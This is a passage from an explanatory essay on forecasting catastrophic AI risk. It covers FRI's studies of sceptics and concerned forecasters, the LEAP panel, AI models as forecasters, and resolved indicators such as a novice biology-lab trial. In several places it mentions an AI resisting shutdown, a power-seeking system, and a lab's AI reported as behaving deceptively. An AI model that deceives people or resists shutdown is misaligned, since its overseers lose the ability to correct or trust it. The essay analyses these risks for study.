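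The omission matters because it concerns how each side reaches its estimate. Teshi, a concerned participant, observed that sceptics tend to list the steps that lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities, while the concerned do the same with the steps that lead to survival. Five steps with a 50% chance each give a combined probability of about 3%, whether they lead to extinction or survival. Someone who hasn't noticed that the other side treats a different outcome as the default could summarise all its other arguments correctly and still find its estimate baffling.

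### Do they expect different things by 2030?

Learning how these indicators turn out would settle little of the disagreement. No single answer to the study's questions would raise the median sceptic's estimate of long-run AI risk above about 1.5%. The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 2% if experts agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment, but that participant saw only a 5% chance of such agreement.

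People who disagree this much could still have a single decisive crux. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest this is unlikely because people with such a crux would already disagree less, but they could disagree about how likely the deciding event is. For example, both camps might put the risk at 50% if some event happened and near zero if it didn't. The concerned would reach 25% by giving the event an even chance, and the sceptics would reach 0.1% by giving it a 1 in 500 chance. They would disagree as much as they do now, and learning whether the event happened would end the disagreement. Nobody in the study found a crux close to this.

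A combination of answers might shift a sceptic's estimate more than any single answer. A sceptic who saw evaluators report dangerous abilities, an AI swing an election and a developer try to shut down a power-seeking system might raise their estimate well above 1.5%, but FRI didn't ask about combinations in this study.

The two camps may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. If the question was about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried person might imagine a system holding off a government, while a sceptic might imagine a program that meets the criteria on a technicality. They might react the same way to the real event, in which case the forecasts would exaggerate how much they disagree about its meaning, and the disagreement might shrink more than VOD suggests.

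### Do they expect different things later on?

At a participant's suggestion, FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When the first bad outcome happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
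| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from the last row that the sceptics see a 30% chance of at least one such outcome and the concerned a 40% chance. (These are medians, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%.) So the sceptics were not relaxed about AI, and one of them, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Both camps thought AI would very probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant gave 2045 as the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic gave 2450. Sceptics thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to deploy powerful systems widely.

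The two camps' thousand-year forecasts agree partly because each combines several different outcomes. The concerned camp's median for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. The sceptics gave a higher chance than the concerned camp, 4% against 2%, to a large fall in wellbeing through human misuse of AI. The gap remains wide when the question also counts catastrophes that leave survivors. The concerned camp put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100 at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%.

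If the sceptics expect most of the danger after 2100, it makes sense that few events before 2030 would move their estimates for this century. The most useful near-term questions for them might be about whether their timetable is wrong. Two sceptics said in follow-up interviews that they would change their views on AI progress if systems could learn from sensory data much as people do, but none of the 37 questions covered this.

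### Is it a difference in worldview?

Some of the disagreement seems to have little to do with AI. The sceptics often started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future tend to fail. The concerned often started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps. Rosenberg and colleagues think these different starting points help explain why few people changed their minds despite so much discussion.

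It's plausible, but they didn't test it. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that nobody knows whether the concerned camp trusts such arguments on other subjects. If it trusts them only about AI, this may be special pleading. Another reader suggested that each side's style of argument follows from its position, since a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it would occur. A third accepted this but thought it did little to strengthen the concerned camp's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had failed to persuade people selected for forecasting well.

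That last point has some merit, but the superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve much sooner, and history may be a better guide to such questions. Running the same exercise on another disputed subject would show whether the two camps still reason differently. FRI lists this among its ideas for future work.

### How far to trust the results

Each camp had only eleven people, so many of the rankings are unreliable. When Rosenberg's team resampled the answers, the questions about growth and alignment researchers stayed near the top for the concerned camp. For the sceptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples, but much of the order below it was noise.

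FRI also chose participants because they disagreed, and left out people with estimates in between. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of opinion in general, and the 5% figure is for the middle pair in an unusually polarised group. The evaluator question would not change the gap for many other pairs, and would widen it for a few.

More time to think could also reverse an answer. After ten minutes, the concerned camp's median estimate was that two escalating AI disasters would raise the risk to 37%. In the hour-long version it was 17%, below their starting estimate, with individual answers from 6% to 90%. On the policy question, the sceptics' median probability rose from 15% for four policies in the short version to 50% for five in the longer one, even though five is harder to achieve and the longer version allowed at most one extra year.

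Actual events also raise doubts about the conditional forecasts. Most concerned participants had said new AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates within two months because of policy responses. If people misjudge their own reactions in this way, some questions that scored zero may matter more than the study suggests.

Critics also found the wording unclear, including that of the evaluator question. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong argued that one of the criteria was much harder than the others for a model that runs on specialised hardware, and that humans would need a team of engineers to meet it. The criteria also leave each evaluator to decide what counts as "effective". If evaluators disagree, a panel determines the majority view, and researchers at Open Philanthropy or a similar group decide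 which evaluators count. A sceptic who distrusts these people might not accept a "yes" result.

The Forecasting Research Institute's public package, *adversarial-collab*, contains the code and each participant's conditional forecasts, so anyone can recalculate the results and catch slips like the 1.22 points. These data can't show whether a different group of 22 people would have found better questions. FRI has invited readers to propose more questions, and language models could now draft many more.

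## Asking how risk depends on the speed of AI progress

Much of the disagreement in the adversarial collaboration was about how soon AI would transform the world. The speed of AI progress over the next few years therefore looks like a promising indicator, and FRI has since asked a much larger group how it would affect the risk.

That group is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys every month. It includes AI scientists, people from the AI industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. FRI also surveys members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (FRI, 2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both the first wave, in summer 2025, and the eighth, in spring 2026.

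The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They did so for a slow-progress scenario, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and the figures that don't assume a scenario come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

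| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

FRI describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 it is more than twelvefold, though from a very low base. Even in the rapid world, half of the century's risk falls after 2050, when AI would have been at least as capable as the best humans for twenty years. (Each figure is a separate median, so subtracting one from another gives only a rough idea.)

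Labelling may explain some of the increase, but it can't explain most of it. Several panelists thought AI was becoming involved in so much that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. If AI runs the weapons in a war that would have happened anyway, a forecaster might count the deaths as caused by AI. But that wouldn't raise the total risk, which is about 7% in the slow world (the median expert attributes about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI, and the risk from AI is 2%) and 15% in the rapid world. Risks from other causes come to about 5% in both, so the panel doesn't seem to expect rapid AI progress to make war or disease much less dangerous on balance.

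### What the answer would be worth

Even with a fivefold difference in risk between the scenarios, the value of learning how fast AI progresses depends on how likely each scenario is. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%. Her risk estimate for 2100 is then 4%, and learning which scenario is true has a POM of 7.8%.

This leaves out moderate progress, the scenario that the panel considers most likely. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used similar scenarios in a separate survey, summarized in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). In the survey's moderate scenario, AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories and finish coding tasks that would take a person five days, and robots can find their way around homes and do basic chores.

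In LEAP's first wave, the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, leaving 49% for moderate progress. The averaging rule then supplies the missing estimate. If the overall risk by 2100 is 5%, the risk in the moderate world has to be about 4.4%:

5% = 23% × 10% + 28% × 2% + 49% × 4.4%

The same calculation gives 1.2% by 2050 and 0.1% by 2030. All three values fall between the slow and rapid figures, which is reassuring because the scenario probabilities are almost a year older than the risk estimates. Risk under moderate progress appears only slightly higher than under slow progress until 2050, but more than twice as high by 2100, so moderate progress may mostly delay the danger.

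With three possible answers, VOI is still the average KL divergence, weighted by how likely each answer is:

| Progress by 2030 | Chance | Risk by 2100 | KL divergence from 5% | Chance × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | 23% | 10% | 0.00897 | 0.00206 |
| Moderate | 49% | 4.4% | 0.00019 | 0.00009 |
| Slow | 28% | 2% | 0.00527 | 0.00148 |
| Total | 100% | 5% | | 0.00363 |

The entropy of a 5% estimate is 0.0862, so POM is 4.2%, a little over half the value in the two-scenario version. The most likely answer is also the least informative, moving the estimate only from 5% to 4.4%. On average, the estimate would move by 2.3 percentage points.

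Using other people's scenario probabilities doesn't raise the value. The economists in FRI's separate survey gave rapid progress 14% and moderate progress 47%, which leaves 39% for slow progress. With these probabilities and the same three risk estimates, POM is 4.1%. The superforecaster who writes as Bayesian Investor (2026) gave 49% to rapid progress, 48% to moderate and 3% to slow. With his probabilities, the risk by 2100 rises to 7.1% but POM falls to 2.6%, because he nearly rules out slow progress, the most reassuring answer.

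The panel's views may be moving toward his. Between the first and eighth waves, superforecasters raised their average expectation for AI's impact by 2040 from 7.5 to 7.9 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, and experts raised theirs from 7.9 to 8.1. If Todd (2026) is right in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters' predictions have recently been among those lagging furthest behind events, the panel may move further.

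The 23% is also a forecast of how panelists will answer, which is not quite a probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a forum post, quotes the LEAP question, in which forecasters estimate what percentage of panelists will choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. A forecaster who was certain that the panel would split 23% rapid, 49% moderate and 28% slow would give exactly the average expert's answers, yet she would learn nothing from the result. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) notes that FRI has since reworded its report to describe the 23% as an expected share of panelists.

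This confusion barely affects the calculation, since the economists' ordinary probabilities give almost the same POM. A harder problem is that the panel may not agree in 2030 on which scenario has happened. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, find that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. If a third of the experts choose each scenario, it's unclear which of the three risk estimates should apply.

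### What the medians hide

The fivefold increase comes from dividing one median by another, and hardly anyone need have made an update of that size. Three invented forecasters, each giving rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, show how this can happen:

| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Increase | POM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2% | 2% | None | 0% |
| Second forecaster | 10% | 10% | None | 0% |
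| Third forecaster | 0.5% | 30% | 60-fold | 36% |
| Calculated from the medians | 2% | 10% | 5-fold | 7.8% |

Two of the three wouldn't change their estimates at all. A fivefold ratio between the medians means only that at least one person's estimate rises fivefold or more. FRI avoided this problem when it measured AI's share of total risk, because it calculated each respondent's share before taking the median. Calculating each respondent's ratio of risk under rapid progress to risk under slow progress, and publishing the spread, would show how many experts think speed matters.

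The 4.2% can't be fairly compared with the scores in *Conditional Trees*, where the experts' top question resolving by 2030 scored 1.26%. *Conditional Trees* averaged individual POMs, which can give a much lower figure than a calculation from group forecasts. The ultimate questions also differ. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would count for LEAP, but it would leave more than seven billion people alive, and someone who thinks speed matters a lot for disasters of that size might think it matters little for extinction. "Rapid progress" also combines many developments, while most of the earlier questions were about one or a few. For a fair comparison, FRI would have to ask the same people about rapid progress and the earlier questions, with the same ultimate question.

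Learning the speed of AI progress would not necessarily make forecasters agree, either. The working paper behind FRI's economic survey, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), finds that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. If the same is true of catastrophes, two people could watch AI become as capable as the rapid scenario describes and still disagree about the danger almost as much as before.

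### Evidence and cause

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress is riskier because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. But their conditional forecasts also reflect everything else they would infer from seeing rapid progress, including the conditions that produced it, so the forecasts don't imply that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths.

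Imagine that some futures are reckless, with companies and countries racing each other and skipping safety work, while others are careful. In both kinds, rapid progress exactly doubles the risk. Racing makes rapid progress more likely, though, so most of the rapid futures are reckless ones. Here are 1,000 such futures:

| | Rapid: futures | Risk | Catastrophes | Slow: futures | Risk | Catastrophes |
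|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 200 | 12% | 24 | 150 | 6% | 9 |
| Careful | 50 | 2% | 1 | 600 | 1% | 6 |
| Total | 250 | 10% | 25 | 750 | 2% | 15 |

A forecaster who knew all this would correctly answer 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress. Now suppose a government could slow progress in every future without making anyone more careful. The 350 reckless futures would have a 6% risk and the 650 careful ones 1%, for an average of 2.75%, which is about a third lower than today's 4%. If the government sped up progress in every future instead, the average would be 5.5%. Rapid progress therefore causes twice as much risk as slow progress, although the conditional forecasts differ by a factor of five.

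The bias can also go the other way. Progress might be slow in 2030 because an AI disaster in 2028 frightened governments into halting development, or because major powers went to war. Slow progress would then be partly a sign of a dangerous world, and the conditional forecasts would understate the effect of speed on risk. A policymaker would also have to specify how she would slow progress, since a treaty, a tax and a chip shortage would have different side effects.

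FRI's panelists drew inferences of this kind when they answered questions on cybercrime. The median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion of losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Since advances in 2029 can't cause fraud in 2026, the panelists must think that 2026 would already look different if progress were going to be rapid, perhaps because criminals would already have better AI. This makes the 2026 figure a small early indicator of which scenario is coming. For 2031 the forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion, and more of that gap could be a direct effect of better AI.

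The ordinary conditional forecast is the right one for someone who only wants to know how worried to be, even when the condition is a measurement. METR (2025) and FRI asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much AI might speed up its own development, and how that would affect society, given various hypothetical evaluation results. A test score doesn't make a model dangerous, so it has little causal effect to separate from its value as evidence, although people may act on the score.

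### When a warning prompts protection

That complication is greatest for disasters. LEAP asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, against 35% for the public. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, so the overall chance of one by then is about 15% or a little more. That probability would make such an event a reasonable candidate for an indicator. But some panelists expected such warnings to trigger protective rules before any disaster could kill 10% of humanity.

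Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of the larger catastrophe at 5%. After a smaller disaster she would go to 10% if nobody did anything, and to 3% if governments adopted strict and well-aimed rules. What she should think on the day of the disaster depends on how likely she considers the rules:

| Chance of strict rules | Her estimate after the disaster |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 6.5% |
| 71% | 5.0% |
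| 90% | 3.7% |

At 71%, the disaster has a POM of zero because the bad news and the expected response cancel out, even though she learns a good deal from it about how dangerous AI is. But once the disaster has happened, learning whether the rules pass has a POM of 4.7%. Listing only the disaster as an indicator would miss this, so it makes sense to pair each warning event with a question about the response.

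The response to a harmful event also has to address the dangers that make up most of the risk. Panelists thought the most likely causes of such an event were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. After a power cut that killed 50 people, a government might make the grid much more robust but do nothing about engineered diseases or systems that evade human control. Most of the drop in risk from 10% to 3% would then not happen.

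LEAP asked about one possible response, and the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A restriction would be hard to interpret, because it would suggest that officials had seen something alarming but would also keep the system out of public hands. The absence of a restriction would be just as hard to interpret. Some panelists expected companies to hold back dangerous systems voluntarily, as Anthropic had done with its Mythos model, so governments wouldn't need to act.

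On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count towards the question because the company had already released both models. Excluding actions taken after release makes the question easier to resolve, but the directive is still relevant to a forecaster judging whether governments will respond to danger.

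Asking forecasters to estimate risk with and without a given protection is another way to separate the danger from the response to it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, forecasters considered two worlds, one in which AI enables 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza and one in which it enables 50%. In both, they estimated a higher risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 than in the baseline. When they also assumed two safeguards, one of which screens customers and orders for suspicious requests, their estimates for both worlds fell close to the baseline.

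A broader survey of experts, described by the University of Queensland (2026), found a similar dependence. The experts thought that if nobody acts to reduce the risks over the next five years, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic mitigations, the number fell to five. These estimates are useful for judging the mitigations, but a forecaster who wants a single estimate of the risk still has to guess whether anyone will adopt those mitigations.

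People can also make a good response more likely by preparing for the disaster. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center have written a "pre-mortem" of an AI-enabled terrorist attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), one of them, Stephen Casper, says that if they can't help prevent such an attack, they hope to speed up an informed discussion afterwards so that it doesn't happen again. If this works, the same attack should raise a forecaster's estimate less than it would have without the preparation.

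### AI systems as forecasters

Splitting a question by speed, recklessness and response soon produces more combinations than people are willing to forecast. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. FRI's superforecasters managed sixteen, but AI systems could forecast many more because they don't get tired. They have also become good at ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting accuracy.

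Models that are good at ordinary forecasting questions may not be good at conditional ones. In 2026, people at FRI told the blog Astral Codex Ten that they had tested this about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions. The models seemed to misunderstand the concept in some way. The people at FRI expected gradual improvement, but thought that models were still worse at such questions than the best superforecasters. They were preparing a benchmark to measure the gap.

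Causal forecasts are harder to check, because nobody can rerun history with one thing changed. In principle, a model could approximate a causal forecast by forecasting every combination of the relevant conditions, as in the table of reckless and careful futures, and comparing cases that differ only in speed. This works only if the conditions include the ones that influence both speed and risk, and exclude the consequences of speed. For example, if rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves no time for protective rules, comparing only futures with the same rules would hide that effect.

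FRI's proposed test uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it forward many times to find the true causal effect, then compare that with a model's forecast. A game is much simpler than the world, but the test could at least show whether models confuse causal questions with conditional ones.

FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, launched in September 2026, runs every week and takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. Each model does its own web research and gives reasons for its answers. At launch, the median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times the LEAP experts' estimates. Individual models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. All four models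 come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may well share some mistakes.

AIRO also tracks smaller losses. The columnist Tim Harford made the case for this in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, arguing that people can observe smaller losses, which may reveal something about larger ones. They would also provide a track record. But each of AIRO's thresholds combines several kinds of harm, so 100,000 deaths count the same as $220 billion of damage. A long run of expensive fraud could cross that threshold but would be little evidence about whether AI will ever kill hundreds of millions of people. Separate series for deaths and money would be more useful indicators.

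AIRO has a more precise measure of the speed of progress than LEAP's scenarios. Its models forecast the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks, six months ahead. In September, their median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, its estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. If that factor holds on average for all scores above the median, learning whether the score is above the median has a POM of about 1.4%. This is modest, but the answer arrives within six months and doesn't depend on a panel's opinion.

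But the factor of 1.42 may not reflect much reasoning. People at FRI told Astral Codex Ten that a model asked to adopt the view that AI will advance very quickly gives higher answers to every question about AI, without really working out the implications. A model told to assume a high benchmark score might do the same.

In March 2027, FRI could check whether the risk estimates change as the models predicted. AIRO uses the highest-scoring models available, so it may have replaced some of the four by then, which could change the estimates even without new evidence. The estimates may also fluctuate from week to week. The launch figure for 2050 was 6%, and less than two weeks later Harford put it at under 5%. To tell these effects apart, FRI would need to keep the original four models running alongside their successors, and ask each one several times just before and just after the score comes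 out.

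## What happened when indicators resolved

AIRO's first six-month forecasts come due in March 2027, but some of the questions about AI that people have been answering for FRI since 2022 have already resolved. The results give a first idea of whether forecasters with good short-range records deserve more trust on long-run questions, and whether forecasters revise their estimates as they said they would.

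### Who was right about AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Some of the biggest surprises were about AI. Participants had forecast models' top scores on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). They had also forecast when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows FRI's figures for the probability each group had given to each outcome.

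| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. In 2015, Tetlock suggested judging two rival views by how likely each had made the events that followed. On the Olympiad result alone, the ratio is 8.6 to 2.3 in the experts' favour, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should now favour the experts by nearly four to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to one, but that is valid only if the results are independent, and they appear to reflect the same underlying surprise.

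The AI experts' more accurate forecasts of the pace of progress don't mean they are right about extinction. On green technology, climate experts were less accurate than superforecasters. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 600,000 tonnes from the experts and 320,000 from the superforecasters. Experts in both fields expected more change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate. People may choose a field partly because they expect it to transform the world, which would produce this pattern whether or not they know more than outsiders.

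Across all 38 questions, the two groups scored about the same. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. FRI says this is because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly.

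The success of "nothing changes" as a forecast is little reason for comfort. The same rule gives extinction a probability of zero, and it would be right every year until extinction happened.

FRI also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This could mean that skill at short-range forecasting has nothing to do with beliefs about extinction, or that 38 questions are too few to measure skill. A noisy measure weakens any correlation:

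Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the measure)

If lasting skill accounts for only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores, and its true correlation with risk estimates is 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.15. With 100 forecasters, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant, so a study of that size would usually fail to detect it. FRI's result therefore doesn't support either camp, but it weakens the argument that the superforecasters' 0.38% deserves more weight because of their record, since a better record within this tournament was not associated with a lower estimate.

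More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters only slightly, by 99 to 91.

### A threshold that fell years early

In a later study of AI and biology, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), FRI asked participants how such results would affect their estimates of risk, which it hadn't done in the tournament. One of the study's indicators resolved almost at once.

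The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a language model matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. An event that multiplies an estimate by five can't have more than a 20% chance of happening. Consistent with this, most respondents expected a model to match the virologists only after 2030.

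FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team in April 2025, months after the respondents had answered.

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience, and 322 remained in the test after review, editing and trials on non-experts. SecureBio found that models had begun to outscore individual virologists in February 2024. So some of the apparent five-year error was probably about what models could already do. Until SecureBio tested virologists, nobody had made the comparison, and the forecasters were guessing at what existing models could do as well as what future ones would do.

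The risk for 2028 should now have been about 1.5%, according to the median expert's own conditional forecast. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the closest check, a survey that FRI began after August 2025. The respondents were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline, although the threshold had fallen in the meantime and the new question also counted outbreaks that do great damage with fewer deaths.

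The second survey had a different panel, with a larger share of superforecasters, so the comparison can't prove that anyone failed to update. Safeguards may also explain some of the result, since AI companies had introduced some protections for their models by then. In the first study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if there were also safeguards on both AI models and DNA orders.

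Another explanation is that the event happened without the other changes the experts had expected to come with it. Someone who expects a machine to match the best virologists in 2032 probably imagines the AI of 2032, with all its other abilities, and makes a conditional forecast for that world. When a 2025 model passed the test, the experts learned that AI was better at virology than they had thought, but also that passing the test required less than they had thought. The second finding is a reason to raise the estimate by less than fivefold.

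### What the virology test measured

A laboratory experiment soon gave a more direct reason to doubt the fivefold increase. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. The models included o3, which had matched the top team of virologists.

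In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a post hoc statistical model of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI access makes success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

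The virology test measures whether a model can answer a question that an expert wrote. The novices often didn't know what to ask, and couldn't always tell when an answer was wrong. When a task required them to choose DNA fragments and materials, the models frequently gave them incorrect ones. About two-thirds of the questions on the virology test include an image, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one. Those who uploaded more images didn't do measurably better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

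So a high score on the test was a poor sign that novices could now do the work. It may be a better sign of how much AI could help trained biologists, who can ask the right questions and notice bad advice, but the trial didn't include any. Anyone who mainly feared an attack by amateurs should have reversed much of the increase in their risk estimate, while someone more worried about professionals had less reason to.

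The result is also less reassuring than "no significant difference" makes it sound. Success was much rarer than Hong and colleagues had planned for, and they calculate that their chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the core tasks was only about 36%. The number of successes still tells us something:

| True success rate with AI | Chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people |
|---|---|
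| 27% (the median forecast) | About 1 in a million |
| 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 66% |

This nearly rules out the large effect forecasters had expected, but a true rate of 10% is still possible. The trial tested models from summer 2025 and gave participants a working laboratory. METR (2026), written by a co-author of the trial, adds that such trials may understate what AI could do in practice, because people take time to learn to use it and others may build better tools around it. He still thinks the result suggests a lower risk from the AI of that time than most experts had inferred from the tests.

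### Did the forecasters change their minds?

Parry and colleagues designed their survey around this trial, and it comes close to directly testing whether people update as they predicted. Before seeing the trial's results, respondents forecast them, estimated the outbreak risk, and said how various results would affect it. Three months after the first survey, when they had learned the results, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again.

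Most had expected much more of the novices. The median forecast was that 12% would finish the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. (On AI benchmarks the superforecasters had been the ones further off, so neither group is simply better at forecasting AI. The superforecasters expected less of it both times, and this time the results were low.)

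After learning the results, 26 people lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Estimates from the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The medians published by Parry and colleagues allow a rough comparison of predicted and actual updates for the group, though not for each person. For a repeat of the trial with newer models, respondents' median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded and 0.7% if 25% did. The ratio between those estimates implies that someone who had expected about 25% and then saw 5% should cut their estimate by more than half, from 0.3% to about 0.13%, whereas the actual median fell by a third.

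This is only weak evidence that people changed their forecasts less than they said they would. The hypothetical results were for a later trial, most people's forecasts covered a range of results, and medians needn't follow the rules that apply to one person's forecasts. Respondents also saw one another's forecasts before answering again, which probably explains some of the narrowing in the range of answers and perhaps some of the nine increases. A group that went through the same three months without learning the trial's results would have helped separate these effects.

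The responses also show that evidence has less effect on estimates for more distant questions. Respondents cut their estimates of whether novices could build a virus by much more than their estimates of an outbreak. An outbreak also depends on things the trial did not test, such as whether anyone with that ability would want to use it. Extinction from AI by 2100 is a more distant question still, and none of the sources of the estimates discussed so far includes a comparable before-and-after survey about it. The follow-up survey that McCaslin and colleagues propose would begin only in 2030.

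### Six indicators as of October 2026

Some of the questions from *Conditional Trees* may be answerable sooner. The table shows the status of five of them, and of the evaluator question from the adversarial collaboration, in early October 2026. The verdicts are one interpretation of the published criteria, not rulings by FRI or Metaculus.

| Indicator | Deadline | Status | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
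| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | Not met | Needs figures up to 2030 |
| AI systems do large-scale purchasing on their own | 2030 | Disputable | Whether general AI agents that can shop count |
| A leading lab's AI behaves deceptively | 2030 | Met | A public report by one top lab is enough |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking AI | 2050 | Disputable | Whether stopping agents or training counts as disabling an AI |
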